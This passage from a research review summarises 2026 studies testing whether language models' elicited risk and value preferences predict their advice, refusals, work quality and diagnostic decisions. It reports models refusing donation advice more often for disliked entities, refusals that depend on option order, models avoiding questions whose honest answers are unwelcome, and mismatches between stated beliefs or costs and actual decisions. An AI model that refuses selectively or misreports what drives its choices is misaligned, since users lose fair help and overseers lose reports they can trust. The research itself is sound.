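| Transitivity | Prefers A to C after preferring A to B and B to C | 0.96 to 1.00 for eleven, 0.86 for Claude 4.5 Haiku |
| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios the same probability | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between A and B when a clearly worse C joins them | 0.12 to 0.92 |

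The models did well on the tests about the portfolios' content and badly on the two about presentation. On the independence test, a score of 0.5 means the odds between A and B changed by a factor of three. Both Claude models scored about 0.5, and GPT-4o scored 0.30.

Buchanan and Foster note that favouring one of two identical portfolios does not harm the investor. But position also affected choices between different portfolios. Across the seven open-weight models, position alone decided none of the 1,260 choices in which one portfolio was clearly better. It decided 14% of the choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of those between portfolios of equal estimated value. For the manufacturer in the earlier example, the order in which two similar supplier quotes arrive could therefore matter more than the model's attitude to risk.

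When Buchanan and Foster asked four of the models to explain their thinking before answering, the effect of position grew in all four and reversed direction in one.

### What happens when the wording changes

Buchanan and Foster then gave the seven open-weight models the same pairs of portfolios in two other wordings, a compact list and a more neutral set of sentences. The risk-aversion estimate for Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 with the compact list, moving it from the second most risk-averse of the seven models to the least. With the neutral sentences, the estimate was 0.0058. The original estimate's standard error was only 0.0004 because it did not include variation between wordings. The estimate for Gemma 4 was much steadier, staying between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three versions.

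A company choosing between models would care most about their ranking, which clearly depended on the wording. The rank correlation calculated from the published estimates is only 0.14 between the original wording and the compact list, and 0.57 between the original wording and the neutral sentences, though seven models are too few for a precise figure. Replacing the portfolios with randomly chosen ones, while keeping the original wording, changed no model's estimate by more than about 12%.

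Many of these models are small or old by late 2026 standards. Mikaelson and colleagues tested newer ones with the coin flip between 20 tokens and nothing. They varied the order of the options, the answer format, and whether the model saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. They also rewrote the prompt in 37 ways, some in the style of a legal document, a drill sergeant or a detective novel. In about 30 more versions, they added a sentence such as "It is a Tuesday" or "This is part of an AI safety evaluation."

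These changes had almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Their certainty equivalents moved by at most 0.19 tokens, and in most cases did not move. Claude Opus 5 was less stable. Its certainty equivalent moved by 0.95 tokens when the options switched places and by 1.46 when the sure amounts appeared together instead of separately. Its answers to an unchanged prompt also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens against 0.03 or less for the other three. (The text of the paper calls Claude the most stable of the four, but larger numbers in its table mean less stability.) For the rewritten prompts and added sentences, the figures leave out the fifth of versions that varied most, so a few versions may have had larger effects.

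Whether Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer depended heavily on the order of the options. One question offered an AI system a choice between a fixed amount of autonomy and a gamble on more. The model refused in 89% of calls when the gamble came first, but in only 1% when the fixed amount came first.

### Why newer models give steadier answers

Answers became steadier over successive generations of OpenAI's models, and the models moved towards risk neutrality. Among the full-size versions, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, against an expected value of 10 tokens. GPT-4.1 had a risk premium of 24%, while GPT-5.6 counts as neutral on this price list. The smaller versions changed less regularly, but by GPT-5.6 they were all within half a token of neutrality.

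Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models' answers have become more risk-neutral and more stable for the same reason. The models increasingly calculate the gamble's expected value and compare it with the sure amount, which gives the same result however the tester phrases the question. If so, the stability comes from how the models solve the problem and need not reflect a lasting attitude to risk.

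Mikaelson and colleagues base this partly on the older models, which were closer to neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning. Both conditions make the calculation easier. They also had two AI models from other developers classify the written explanations for more than 13,000 choices of the option with the lower expected value, and for a sample of the other choices. The choices came from an older and a newer model in each of seven families.

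The explanations showed that arithmetic errors rarely accounted for the older models' choices against expected value. Most of these models stated an expected value in at least 93% of such cases, and the figure was rarely wrong, but the story in the prompt overrode it. Newer models more often ignored the story. Among the choices that followed expected value, the share of explanations that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This evidence is only suggestive because, as Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge, written explanations may not reflect what drives a model's choice.

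Some cautious answers were stable too. When the bad result in a prompt would trigger a definite disaster, such as a bridge closing or the seizure of a bank, rewording the prompt shifted the certainty equivalent by only 1 to 6% of the range between the best and worst outcomes, compared with 15 to 24% when the bad result was just a lower number, such as fewer trips or less revenue. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that answers are stable whenever one rule clearly applies, whether that rule is to maximise expected value or never to risk the disaster. Their suggestion rests on three scenarios of each kind.

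### Changing the stakes, the beneficiary and the consequence

A model that gives the same answer to every version of one coin flip may still answer differently when the payoff or its recipient changes. Mikaelson and colleagues tested the effect of the payoff by replacing tokens with dollars and raising the gamble's expected value from $10 to $10 million. The gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value. In a separate test, they varied who would receive the tokens. The table gives the risk premiums, and the dollar figures are approximate.

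| Model | Own tokens | A person's tokens | $10 gamble | $10 million gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | neutral | neutral | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | neutral | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | neutral | neutral | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4% | neutral | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| Qwen3 8B | neutral | neutral | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

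Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than Claude Sonnet 5 in the token tests but less cautious in the dollar tests. A company that wanted the bolder model would choose Sonnet based on the token tests and Opus based on the dollar tests. The difference in spread between the gambles cannot explain the reversal, because the dollar gamble was narrower and a given premium on it indicates more caution.

Premiums rose with the stakes in all four of the larger commercial models. At $10 million, Sonnet would accept about $7.6 million instead of the gamble, giving up $2.4 million of expected value. The gamble's narrow spread limits the premium to 50%, so Sonnet's 24% is nearly half the possible maximum. The prompt stated the expected value, so a failure to calculate it does not explain the models' caution. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the human tendency to be more careful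 with larger sums from their training text, or that safety training makes them more careful as the consequences grow, but their data cannot separate the two explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol became more cautious as the sums rose, even though it gave almost identical answers to dozens of versions of the token question.

In their example, a hedge fund manager tests a model with a small sum before giving it the whole portfolio. If the manager is risk neutral and the trial goes well, the model's extra caution with the full amount could cost millions in expected returns.

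Five of the nine models in the full study also changed their answers when the beneficiary changed, and all five were at least as cautious when choosing for a person as for any other recipient. Kimi K3 shifted the most, with its certainty equivalent falling from 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself to 7.76 when choosing for a person. Claude Opus 5 was least cautious when choosing for another AI, with a certainty equivalent of 9.48 tokens. Sonnet, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen showed no meaningful difference between recipients.

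Mikaelson and colleagues then told the models what the tokens would determine. In some prompts, more tokens gave the AI that received them more computing power, and in others they steered its future replies more strongly towards helpful behaviour. Each token given to a person was worth $10. Eight of the nine models responded to at least one of these consequences. Of 42 valid comparisons, 20 showed a statistically reliable shift, and 18 of those shifts were towards caution.

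The pattern differed between models. Claude Opus 5 became more cautious whenever the consequence fell on an AI, by up to 1.18 tokens, but adding money made no difference to its choices for a person. Gemini 3.8 Flash reacted only when a person's money was at stake, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not react to any of the changes. The effects of beneficiary and consequence roughly added up. Choosing for a person lowered Gemini's certainty equivalent by 0.39 tokens and attaching money lowered it by another 0.67, for a total change of 1.06. A tester could add such effects to predict the result of an untested combination, but only after measuring each effect separately for that model.

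### Realistic vignettes

Mikaelson and colleagues also put the gambles into thirteen short stories with realistic detail. Six were about human affairs, such as medical treatment, drought-resistant crops and a pension fund. The other seven were about an AI system's own position, including its energy budget, its number of users and its freedom to act without human review. Every story still offered a choice between a sure result and an even chance of a better or worse one.

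Most models stayed close to risk neutral in most of the thirteen stories. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk averse, with a premium above 20%, in six of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk averse in only one, in which a manager invests teachers' pensions in either a fund with a steady return or one that returns 12% or 2% a year. That story is the only one about investing money, which makes it the closest to a financial agent's work.

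Their written explanations mentioned the fund's fixed obligations to retired teachers, for whom a shortfall would do more harm than a surplus would do good. That is a sensible reason for caution, and a human fund manager might well give it. Mikaelson and colleagues accept that different situations can call for different attitudes to risk, so a model that changes its behaviour with context is not necessarily making a mistake. However, such a model's behaviour is harder to predict from its choices about a coin flip.

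A high premium in a vignette may not reflect risk aversion. In one reply, Claude Opus 5 chose a rule that let it make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review over a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. The gamble's expected value is 45, so the price list implies a premium of at least 69%. But Claude wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and saw oversight as a way to catch its errors. A chooser who does not want more of something has no reason to gamble for it, whatever their attitude to risk, so testers can infer risk aversion from the price list only if they know that the chooser wants more.

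Mikaelson and colleagues also measured how each model treated bare gambles of similar size and spread, to separate the effect of a story from that of its numbers. Compared with this baseline, nine of the thirteen stories made Claude Opus 5 more cautious. Llama 4 Maverick was more cautious with the bare gambles. It valued a coin flip between $400 and nothing at only about $123, 38% below its average payoff of $200, but became nearly risk-neutral once a prompt told it who was deciding and why. In its written reasoning for the bare gambles, it treated the decision maker's attitude to risk as unknown and assumed one. An audit with bare gambles would therefore overestimate Llama's caution in these stories and underestimate Claude's.

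For several other models, choices in the bare gamble predicted choices in the other conditions well. Sonnet showed no reliable shift in any of the 21 token and story conditions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro each showed one, in the pension story. Their predecessors had each shifted in 5 to 13 conditions. This is the study's best evidence that audits of newer models might transfer. But every vignette stated the odds and the payoffs, so a model could answer each one with the same calculation it used for the coin flip. Mikaelson and colleagues say their results are not guaranteed to predict what models do as agents.

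### Two ways of asking what something is worth

A purchasing agent also has to judge how much its user would pay for something. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give compatible answers when asked about this in different ways. They described a user's tastes to six models and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, so the answers are estimates of the user's preferences, not the models' own.

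Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $300 for one flight and $380 for another, and the airlines charge $250 and $350. The traveller would gain $50 from the first flight and $30 from the second. If the tester then asks what change in the second price would make the flights equally attractive, the model's answer should be a $20 cut.

The models' answers often failed this check. Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the replies, so that random variation would not count as inconsistency. Depending on the model, the two methods gave reliably different answers in 42 to 88% of comparisons. Both methods usually still favoured the same option, but they clearly favoured opposite options in one to six of the 48 comparisons for each model. In those cases, the agent's choice would depend on how its software phrased the question.

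Ford and colleagues also looked for the set of dollar values that best fitted all of a model's answers. They divided the questions into nine groups, by product and type of user. For five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, even the best-fitting values missed the answers by more than chance could explain in all nine groups. For Qwen 3.6 27B, this happened in only four groups. Qwen was probably not more consistent, because its average errors were among the largest. Its answers seem to have varied so much that inconsistencies were harder to detect.

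The typical error was 2 to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19 to 45% for hotels. The questions differed between products, so hotels are not necessarily harder in general. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people's answers about willingness to pay also depend on phrasing. The study's results cannot show whether the models are less consistent than the customers they stand in for, or which of a model's two answers is closer to what the customer wants.

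### When a model may decline to choose

Most of these tests force a model to choose between A and B, even if it has no clear preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models may also answer "equal preference" or "depends". They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They then gave the models 3,000 written dilemmas in which the values conflicted, and compared the two sets of rankings. Like Gu and colleagues, they call the choices in the dilemmas "revealed" preferences, although those choices had no real consequences.

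When the models had to choose every time, the match between their rankings from the abstract questions and from the dilemmas varied widely. Allowing neutral answers only in the abstract questions improved the match for most models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Mahajan and colleagues leave neutral answers out of the rankings, so the abstract ranking now used only comparisons on which the model took a side, and these better predicted its choices in the dilemmas.

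When the dilemmas also allowed the extra answers, the correlation instead fell to around zero or below. Many models answered "depends" or "equal preference" so often that few decisive choices remained. This shows that the models had made many of their earlier choices only because the test required one, but not that their values had changed or that they had contradicted themselves.

The format also affects whether more capable models appear more consistent. When only the abstract questions included the extra answers, more capable models showed a closer match between the two rankings, with a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models. There was no such relationship with either of the other formats.

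Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make each model's choices match its stated ranking by showing it that ranking before the dilemmas. The match improved for a few models but worsened for many, including the Claude models. Reminding a model of its stated values is therefore not a reliable way to make its choices follow them.

A deployed agent can often do the equivalent of answering "depends". The manufacturer's agent could ask for instructions, request another quote or split the order between both suppliers. An audit that allows only A or B cannot measure how often it would do so.

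### Why a repeatable answer may not transfer

Repeating a question removes most of the random error in a model's answers, but what remains may still include an effect of the test itself. A model's score can be written as

X = T + F + e

where T is the attitude that also guides the deployed agent, F is the effect of the test's format on that model, and e is random error. Suppose the three are independent. Averaging many repetitions removes e but leaves both T and F, so the reliability of repeated scores approaches 1 however large F is. If the agent's behaviour depends only on T, the correlation between the averaged score and that behaviour is

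√[variance of T / (variance of T + variance of F)]

If F accounts for three-quarters of the remaining differences between models, this correlation is 0.5, even though every repetition of the test gives the same ranking. Rewording the prompt reduces the part of F that comes from particular phrases, but it does not remove what all the versions share, such as small stakes, known odds and a single number to maximise.

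The coin flip may barely measure T in models that calculate expected value. Two such models will have the same certainty equivalent, but they could still choose different suppliers for the manufacturer's bearings. Each has to estimate the odds that the container will clear customs and judge how much an uncertain discount matters to a factory with a fixed budget. If the ordering system supplied the odds and told the agent to minimise expected cost, the coin-flip result would be much more likely to predict its choice of supplier, because the agent could solve both problems the same way.

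## Whether elicited preferences predict advice, refusals and quality of work

An audit is useful to the manufacturer only if its results carry over to the model's work outside the audit. Researchers have tested this with ordinary language tasks, ranking a model's preferences in one set of conversations and then checking whether the ranking predicts its advice, its refusals or the quality of its work in others. Much of this research responds to the argument by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that large models have coherent value systems, which increasingly guide their decisions.

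### A ranking of 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, in both orders, and asked which state the model would prefer. The models could answer only A or B.

To turn these choices into a ranking, the researchers fitted a random utility model like the one described earlier, but with normally distributed noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

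P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose x has an average utility of 1.0, y has 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18. The fraction is then 0.6/0.6 = 1, so the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the averages and variances that best match all the observed choices. If a single set of values predicts the choices well, the preferences are coherent.

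The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triplets formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the fitted values would be dangerous in an agent that acted on them. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Mazeika and colleagues made one check outside the A-or-B format by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models gave their highest-ranked answer more than 60% of the time. But the models were still saying what they would choose in an imaginary situation, so the result doesn't show whether the ranking affects other kinds of work.

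### Donation advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested this more widely in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They asked five unnamed leading models to choose between 72 entities that a user might donate to, covering all 2,556 pairs five times each, and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. They then measured the models' behaviour in separate queries, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. No prompt told a model to act on its preferences.

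The table lists the behaviours roughly in order of how closely they resemble the original test. Each correlation compares entities within one model, so the study tests whether an audit predicts which options a model will favour, not whether it can rank models against each other.

| Behaviour | What the model had to do | Rank correlation with its pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | Rank 36 of the entities in one reply | 0.91 to 0.92 |
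| Advice on a pair | Tell a user which of two entities to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advice on a lump sum | Divide $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusals | Advise on a pair, with repeated attempts if it refused | 0.57 to 0.83 (fewer refusals for preferred entities) |
| Accuracy | Answer reading questions to win a donation for an entity | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, −0.24 in one, no significant link in two |
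| Agent tasks | Solve longer problems with tools to win a donation | No significant difference between favourite and least favourite entities |

The pairwise preferences predicted advice on pairs slightly better than they predicted the models' own direct rankings. The comparison is rough because the direct rankings covered only half the entities, but it suggests that the question's format (pairs or a ranking) affected the answers at least as much as whether it asked for advice or for the model's own preferences. The advice prompt also said that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. Even so, users could unknowingly receive advice that follows a model's preferences.

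To measure refusals, Slama and colleagues repeated each request for donation advice up to 100 times, stopping when the model gave it. All five models refused more often when the choice involved entities they liked less. Three of them also gave different reasons for refusing depending on how much they liked the entities. They nearly always called the donation a personal decision when the request involved their favourite entities, but gave that reason only 51 to 61% of the time for their least favourite, when they more often said that they had to stay neutral.

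The accuracy test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The prompt described a competition in which the user's correct answers would earn money for a particular entity. In the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. The correlation was as high as 0.64 despite this small difference because averaging over 9,427 questions removed most of the random variation. In the model with a negative correlation, the result missed the study's threshold for significance on these questions but met it on a smaller set.

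The agent tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and Cybench, a set of computer security challenges. Because these tasks are expensive to run, Slama and colleagues used only each model's five favourite and five least favourite entities. They warn that the test could have missed small effects. On GAIA, each model made 1,325 attempts per group (53 tasks, five entities and five runs). If the attempts were independent, a difference of less than about 3 or 4 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the test would have missed an effect as small as the one on BoolQ. They also kept written reasoning to a minimum, so their results may not apply to agents that deliberate before acting.

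### Writing for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models write better when good work would bring about an outcome they prefer. They used Mazeika and colleagues' method to rank outcomes by preference for each of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The outcomes were policy proposals and lives saved among people of different religions, people of different countries, and animals of different species. The rankings predicted an average of 94% of the choices not used to fit them, so the preferences were highly coherent.

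The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, a model wrote one text for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. The prompts were otherwise identical. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, ranked saving 60 giraffes near the top of the animal outcomes and saving one jellyfish near the bottom. Three other AI models judged which text was better, without seeing the promised outcomes.

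More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie. Among the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval: 48.7 to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome.

This result would mean little unless the models could write better and the judges could recognise better writing. Zhou and Ackerman confirmed both by running the same competition with one fixed outcome, a healthcare project at a children's hospital, and adding an instruction to try as hard as possible to one of the two prompts. The text written with that instruction won 76.8% of the time, and the advantage was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Even the upper end of the interval for preferred outcomes is only about an eighth as far above 50%.

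The models might still have ignored the sentence about the sponsor. To check this, Zhou and Ackerman promised funding for harmful causes and compared the results with a competition that had no sponsor. Excluding refusals, the texts written for harmful causes won only 40.5% of the time, so at least some promised outcomes affected the writing.

The harmful causes also make the main result harder to interpret. Models presumably dislike such outcomes, so writing worse for them could be an effect of preference. It could also be a partial refusal learned in safety training. Most of the low-ranked outcomes in the main experiment were still good, such as saving one jellyfish, so the experiment mainly compared good outcomes with better ones. Models did rank some policy proposals very low, such as a total ban on abortion. But even among policies, a larger preference gap between the two outcomes did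 not reliably produce a larger difference in quality.

Further checks made other explanations less likely. Preferred outcomes did not improve essays even when the models could reason before writing. They also produced no better essays than an ordinary prompt did. The instruction to try hard had easily beaten that prompt, so the models had room to improve. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models, so their results may not apply to those models.

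### Choosing a task and then doing it

Nobody funded the outcomes that Zhou and Ackerman's sponsor promised, but choices in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had real consequences because each model had to do the task it chose. The study offered 20 models two tasks at a time. Each model named its choice on the first line of its reply and then began the work.

In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work of similar length, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

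In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, with most of the questions taken from Quora. The gap between a model's most and least preferred types of question was typically over 600 Elo points, which means the model would choose the preferred type about 97% of the time. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. These questions scored 310 points lower than otherwise similar ones, so models would choose the other question about 86% of the time.

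The last experiment used professional assignments from GDPval, a benchmark based on 44 occupations. Models preferred professional, scientific and technical work, and tended to avoid real estate, retail, and finance and insurance. The models agreed less with one another about these assignments than about the questions.

Wang and colleagues call these preferences "revealed" and the test "incentive-compatible", meaning that a model does best by choosing the task it truly prefers. They argue that having to do the chosen task serves the same purpose as real payouts in experiments on people. They stopped the GDPval work after 300 tokens (words or parts of words), but the models had no information about this cutoff when they chose. The argument works only if it matters to a model which task it does, and the experiment does not establish that. Training could have made models more likely to pick certain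 descriptions even if it doesn't matter to them which task they then do.

The choices are still closer to the preferences agents reveal in the field than choices between imaginary outcomes are. An agent with a queue of jobs might face a similar decision, and its operator would care which jobs it put off, whatever the reason. But the format is artificial, and six of the 20 models strongly favoured either the first or second option regardless of its content.

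Wang and colleagues also gave the models free time. The essays they wrote without tools would have been a poor guide to what each model did with tools. When the models could only write, 84% of their 400 essays were contemplative, and many shared themes such as memory and attention. When they could also run programs and search the web, their activities differed much more. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to produce mathematical images, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

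### Whether a promised reward is an incentive

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that choice tests do not identify desires that motivate a model's work. Slama and colleagues suggest this may be because training models to be helpful outweighs their preferences whenever a user needs good work, or because the preferences are shallow associations that affect rankings and little else. But the results would look the same if models had motivating preferences that a promise in a prompt failed to engage.

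Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Motivation in Large Language Models* that preferences affect work. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate their motivation for about 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. Ratings given before a task correlated at 0.33 with the quality of the finished work, as judged by an AI model. However, the correlation is across different tasks, and some of the low-rated ones were impossible or nearly so, such as counting to a billion. The ratings may therefore partly be predictions of how well the model will do. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the reward.

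Promises of money have also failed to improve work. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and completing small sudokus. Average accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt promised 50 cents per correct answer and 68.1% when it said there was no payment. A simple explanation is that every prompt in the study already asked for the highest possible accuracy, so the promised money added nothing. Belotti and colleagues instead argue that a model cannot vary its effort because every query triggers a fixed computation. That is hard to reconcile with the large effect of Zhou and Ackerman's instruction to try hard. Models that reason before answering can also vary how much reasoning they write.

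Imaginary rewards can influence models' choices. When Nahum and colleagues promised $1,000 for completing one of two tasks, models became more likely to choose that task, but the promise did not reliably improve their work. Several models also became more cautious when Mikaelson and colleagues changed what the tokens in a gamble would buy, although nobody delivered the purchases.

Incentives also had a clear effect when they changed which action was best. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had two agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claimed to value them. Some versions imposed a penalty for misstating that value. When the penalty was larger than anything an agent could gain by lying, the five models that reason before answering almost stopped exaggerating. The average response to the penalty was 0.25 on the researchers' standardised scale,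 compared with 0.01 to 0.08 in four other settings, where the incentive only restated a goal the agent already had. Zaman and colleagues call such incentives inert, although Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 had responses of about 0.2 in one of those settings.

The bargaining tokens and the 50 cents per correct answer were both imaginary, so the difference cannot be due to one reward being real. The penalty changed the best answer for an agent that wanted more tokens, whereas a prize for a good essay does not change the best response, because the prompt already asks for a good essay. This suggests that preferences affect behaviour mainly when the instructions leave a choice open, as they do when a user asks which of two entities to support. This explanation fits most of the evidence on advice, refusals and choice of task, but it does not easily explain why models wrote worse for harmful causes, or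 why two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity stood to gain. The studies also used different models and tasks, so the explanation needs a direct test.

One such test could change a model's preferences by altering its internal activity. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that tracked its preferences between tasks. Strengthening the pattern for one task and weakening it for the other could move the chance that the model chose a given task from about 5% to about 95%, so the pattern influences choices as well as tracking them. Applying the same method while a model writes could show whether the pattern also influences the quality of the work. Experimenters could also offer a reward they can deliver, such as letting a model do a task it prefers after it has done a dull one well.

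Choosing a supplier is more like recommending a donation than writing a better essay, so an audit might still predict the manufacturer's orders despite the weak results on quality of work. But Slama and colleagues' predictions were best when the models compared the same entities, two at a time, in both the test and the task. A purchasing agent also has to deal with uncertain odds and with suppliers who respond to its decisions, and a ranking of entities covers neither.

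## Whether elicited preferences predict decisions under uncertainty and in games

When the odds are uncertain or a supplier can respond, a purchasing agent's orders depend on its beliefs as well as its preferences. Several studies have tested whether measured preferences still predict a model's decisions in these cases.

Gu and colleagues found early evidence that a model's general statements about risk poorly predict its choices. Six of their 23 general questions concerned risk. GPT-4.1's answers shifted by an average of 47 percentage points between these questions and the concrete scenarios, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 26. GPT-4.1 completely reversed its position on one of the six. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took sides in the scenarios but gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, so they left it out of the comparison.

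Some of this gap comes from differences between the questions. One general question was whether people put looks before income when they choose a partner, while the corresponding scenarios had the model choose a partner as a particular person. A model can answer these differently without being inconsistent. Other scenarios changed the drawbacks of an action, which can be a good reason to change an answer. Later studies have tried to separate a model's beliefs from its preferences.

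### Inferring costs from decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical diagnoses in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They described a patient and asked a model for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They inferred from many such answers how bad the model seemed to consider a false alarm, a miss and a deferral.

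Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 4. If the probability of disease is p, diagnosing it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × 1 and ruling it out has an expected harm of p × 4. The two are equal when p is 20%. An observer can also work backwards and infer that a model that starts to diagnose the disease once its stated probability passes 20% treats a miss as 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as harmful as a false alarm.

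Suppose the model can also defer, with a loss of 0.5, compared with 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss. If p is the probability of disease, ruling the disease out has the lowest expected loss when 4p is less than 0.5, so when p is below 12.5%. Diagnosing it has the lowest expected loss when 1 − p is less than 0.5, so when p is above 50%. Between those points, the model should defer. The upper switching point shows that the loss from a deferral is half the loss from a false alarm, and the lower one shows that the loss from a miss is 0.5/0.125 = 4 times the loss from a false alarm.

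Models do not switch this sharply, so Yamin and colleagues fitted a random utility model, in which the option with the lowest expected cost is the most likely choice but not a certain one. If a wrong diagnosis costs 1, a missed disease costs 4, and the probability of disease is 30%, the expected costs are 0.7 for diagnosing and 1.2 for ruling out. A model that cannot defer then has a 62% chance of diagnosing. If the two errors cost 10 and 40 instead, the chance is 99%. The overall size of the costs therefore reflects how consistently the model chooses, and only their ratios describe its preferences.

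The method assumes that a model acts on the probabilities it states. If a model's stated probability is 20% but it acts as if the probability were 33%, it treats a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, and the observer wrongly estimates that it treats a miss as four times as bad.

### Whether stated probabilities account for decisions

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on the probabilities they report. Both studies used the same four diagnostic tasks (heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children) and the same models (GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout).

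Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses half of them with it. If the 30% reflects all the information the model uses, the disease should be equally common among the diagnosed and undiagnosed patients. If 40% of the diagnosed patients have it but only 20% of the others do, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probability left out.

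All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but the failures were often small. Adding a model's decision to its stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama and 5 to 6% for the other three models. In several combinations, adding the decision made no measurable difference.

The second test was whether choices shift towards actions that suit a sick patient as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the choices may have stayed the same over part of the range, and for Llama on the fever task they sometimes moved the wrong way. Neither test requires any assumption about how bad the model considers each mistake. A sufficiently skilful model could pass both while misreporting its beliefs.

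The probabilities reported by the stronger models are therefore usable approximations. Averaging five reports for each patient typically changed the inferred cost ratios by less than 2%, so random variation in the reports had little effect. But averaging does not correct the error when a model always reports too low a probability.

### Stated costs against inferred costs

The cost study also asked the models directly how they weighed the three outcomes, in general and for specific patients. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's stated probabilities, predicted its decision.

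| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the patient | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |

The inferred costs did better for every model, though only slightly for Llama. They had an advantage, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit the models' decisions and apparently scored them on the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, and a cost of deferral near zero fits such a model because it predicts deferral whatever the patient's condition. This may be why, for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on the diabetes task, the inferred costs matched 99% of decisions and the costs it stated in general matched none.

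In a harder test, Yamin and colleagues used the inferred costs to forecast the effect of a new instruction. They told the models which costs to use and predicted how much the total cost of the models' decisions would fall if the models adopted those costs and kept their beliefs. The predicted and actual reductions had a correlation of 0.56. When the researchers instead used the costs implied by the models' new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.91. Most of the forecasting error therefore came from models that only partly adopted the costs they were given. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a quarter of the cost ratios moved away from the instructed values.

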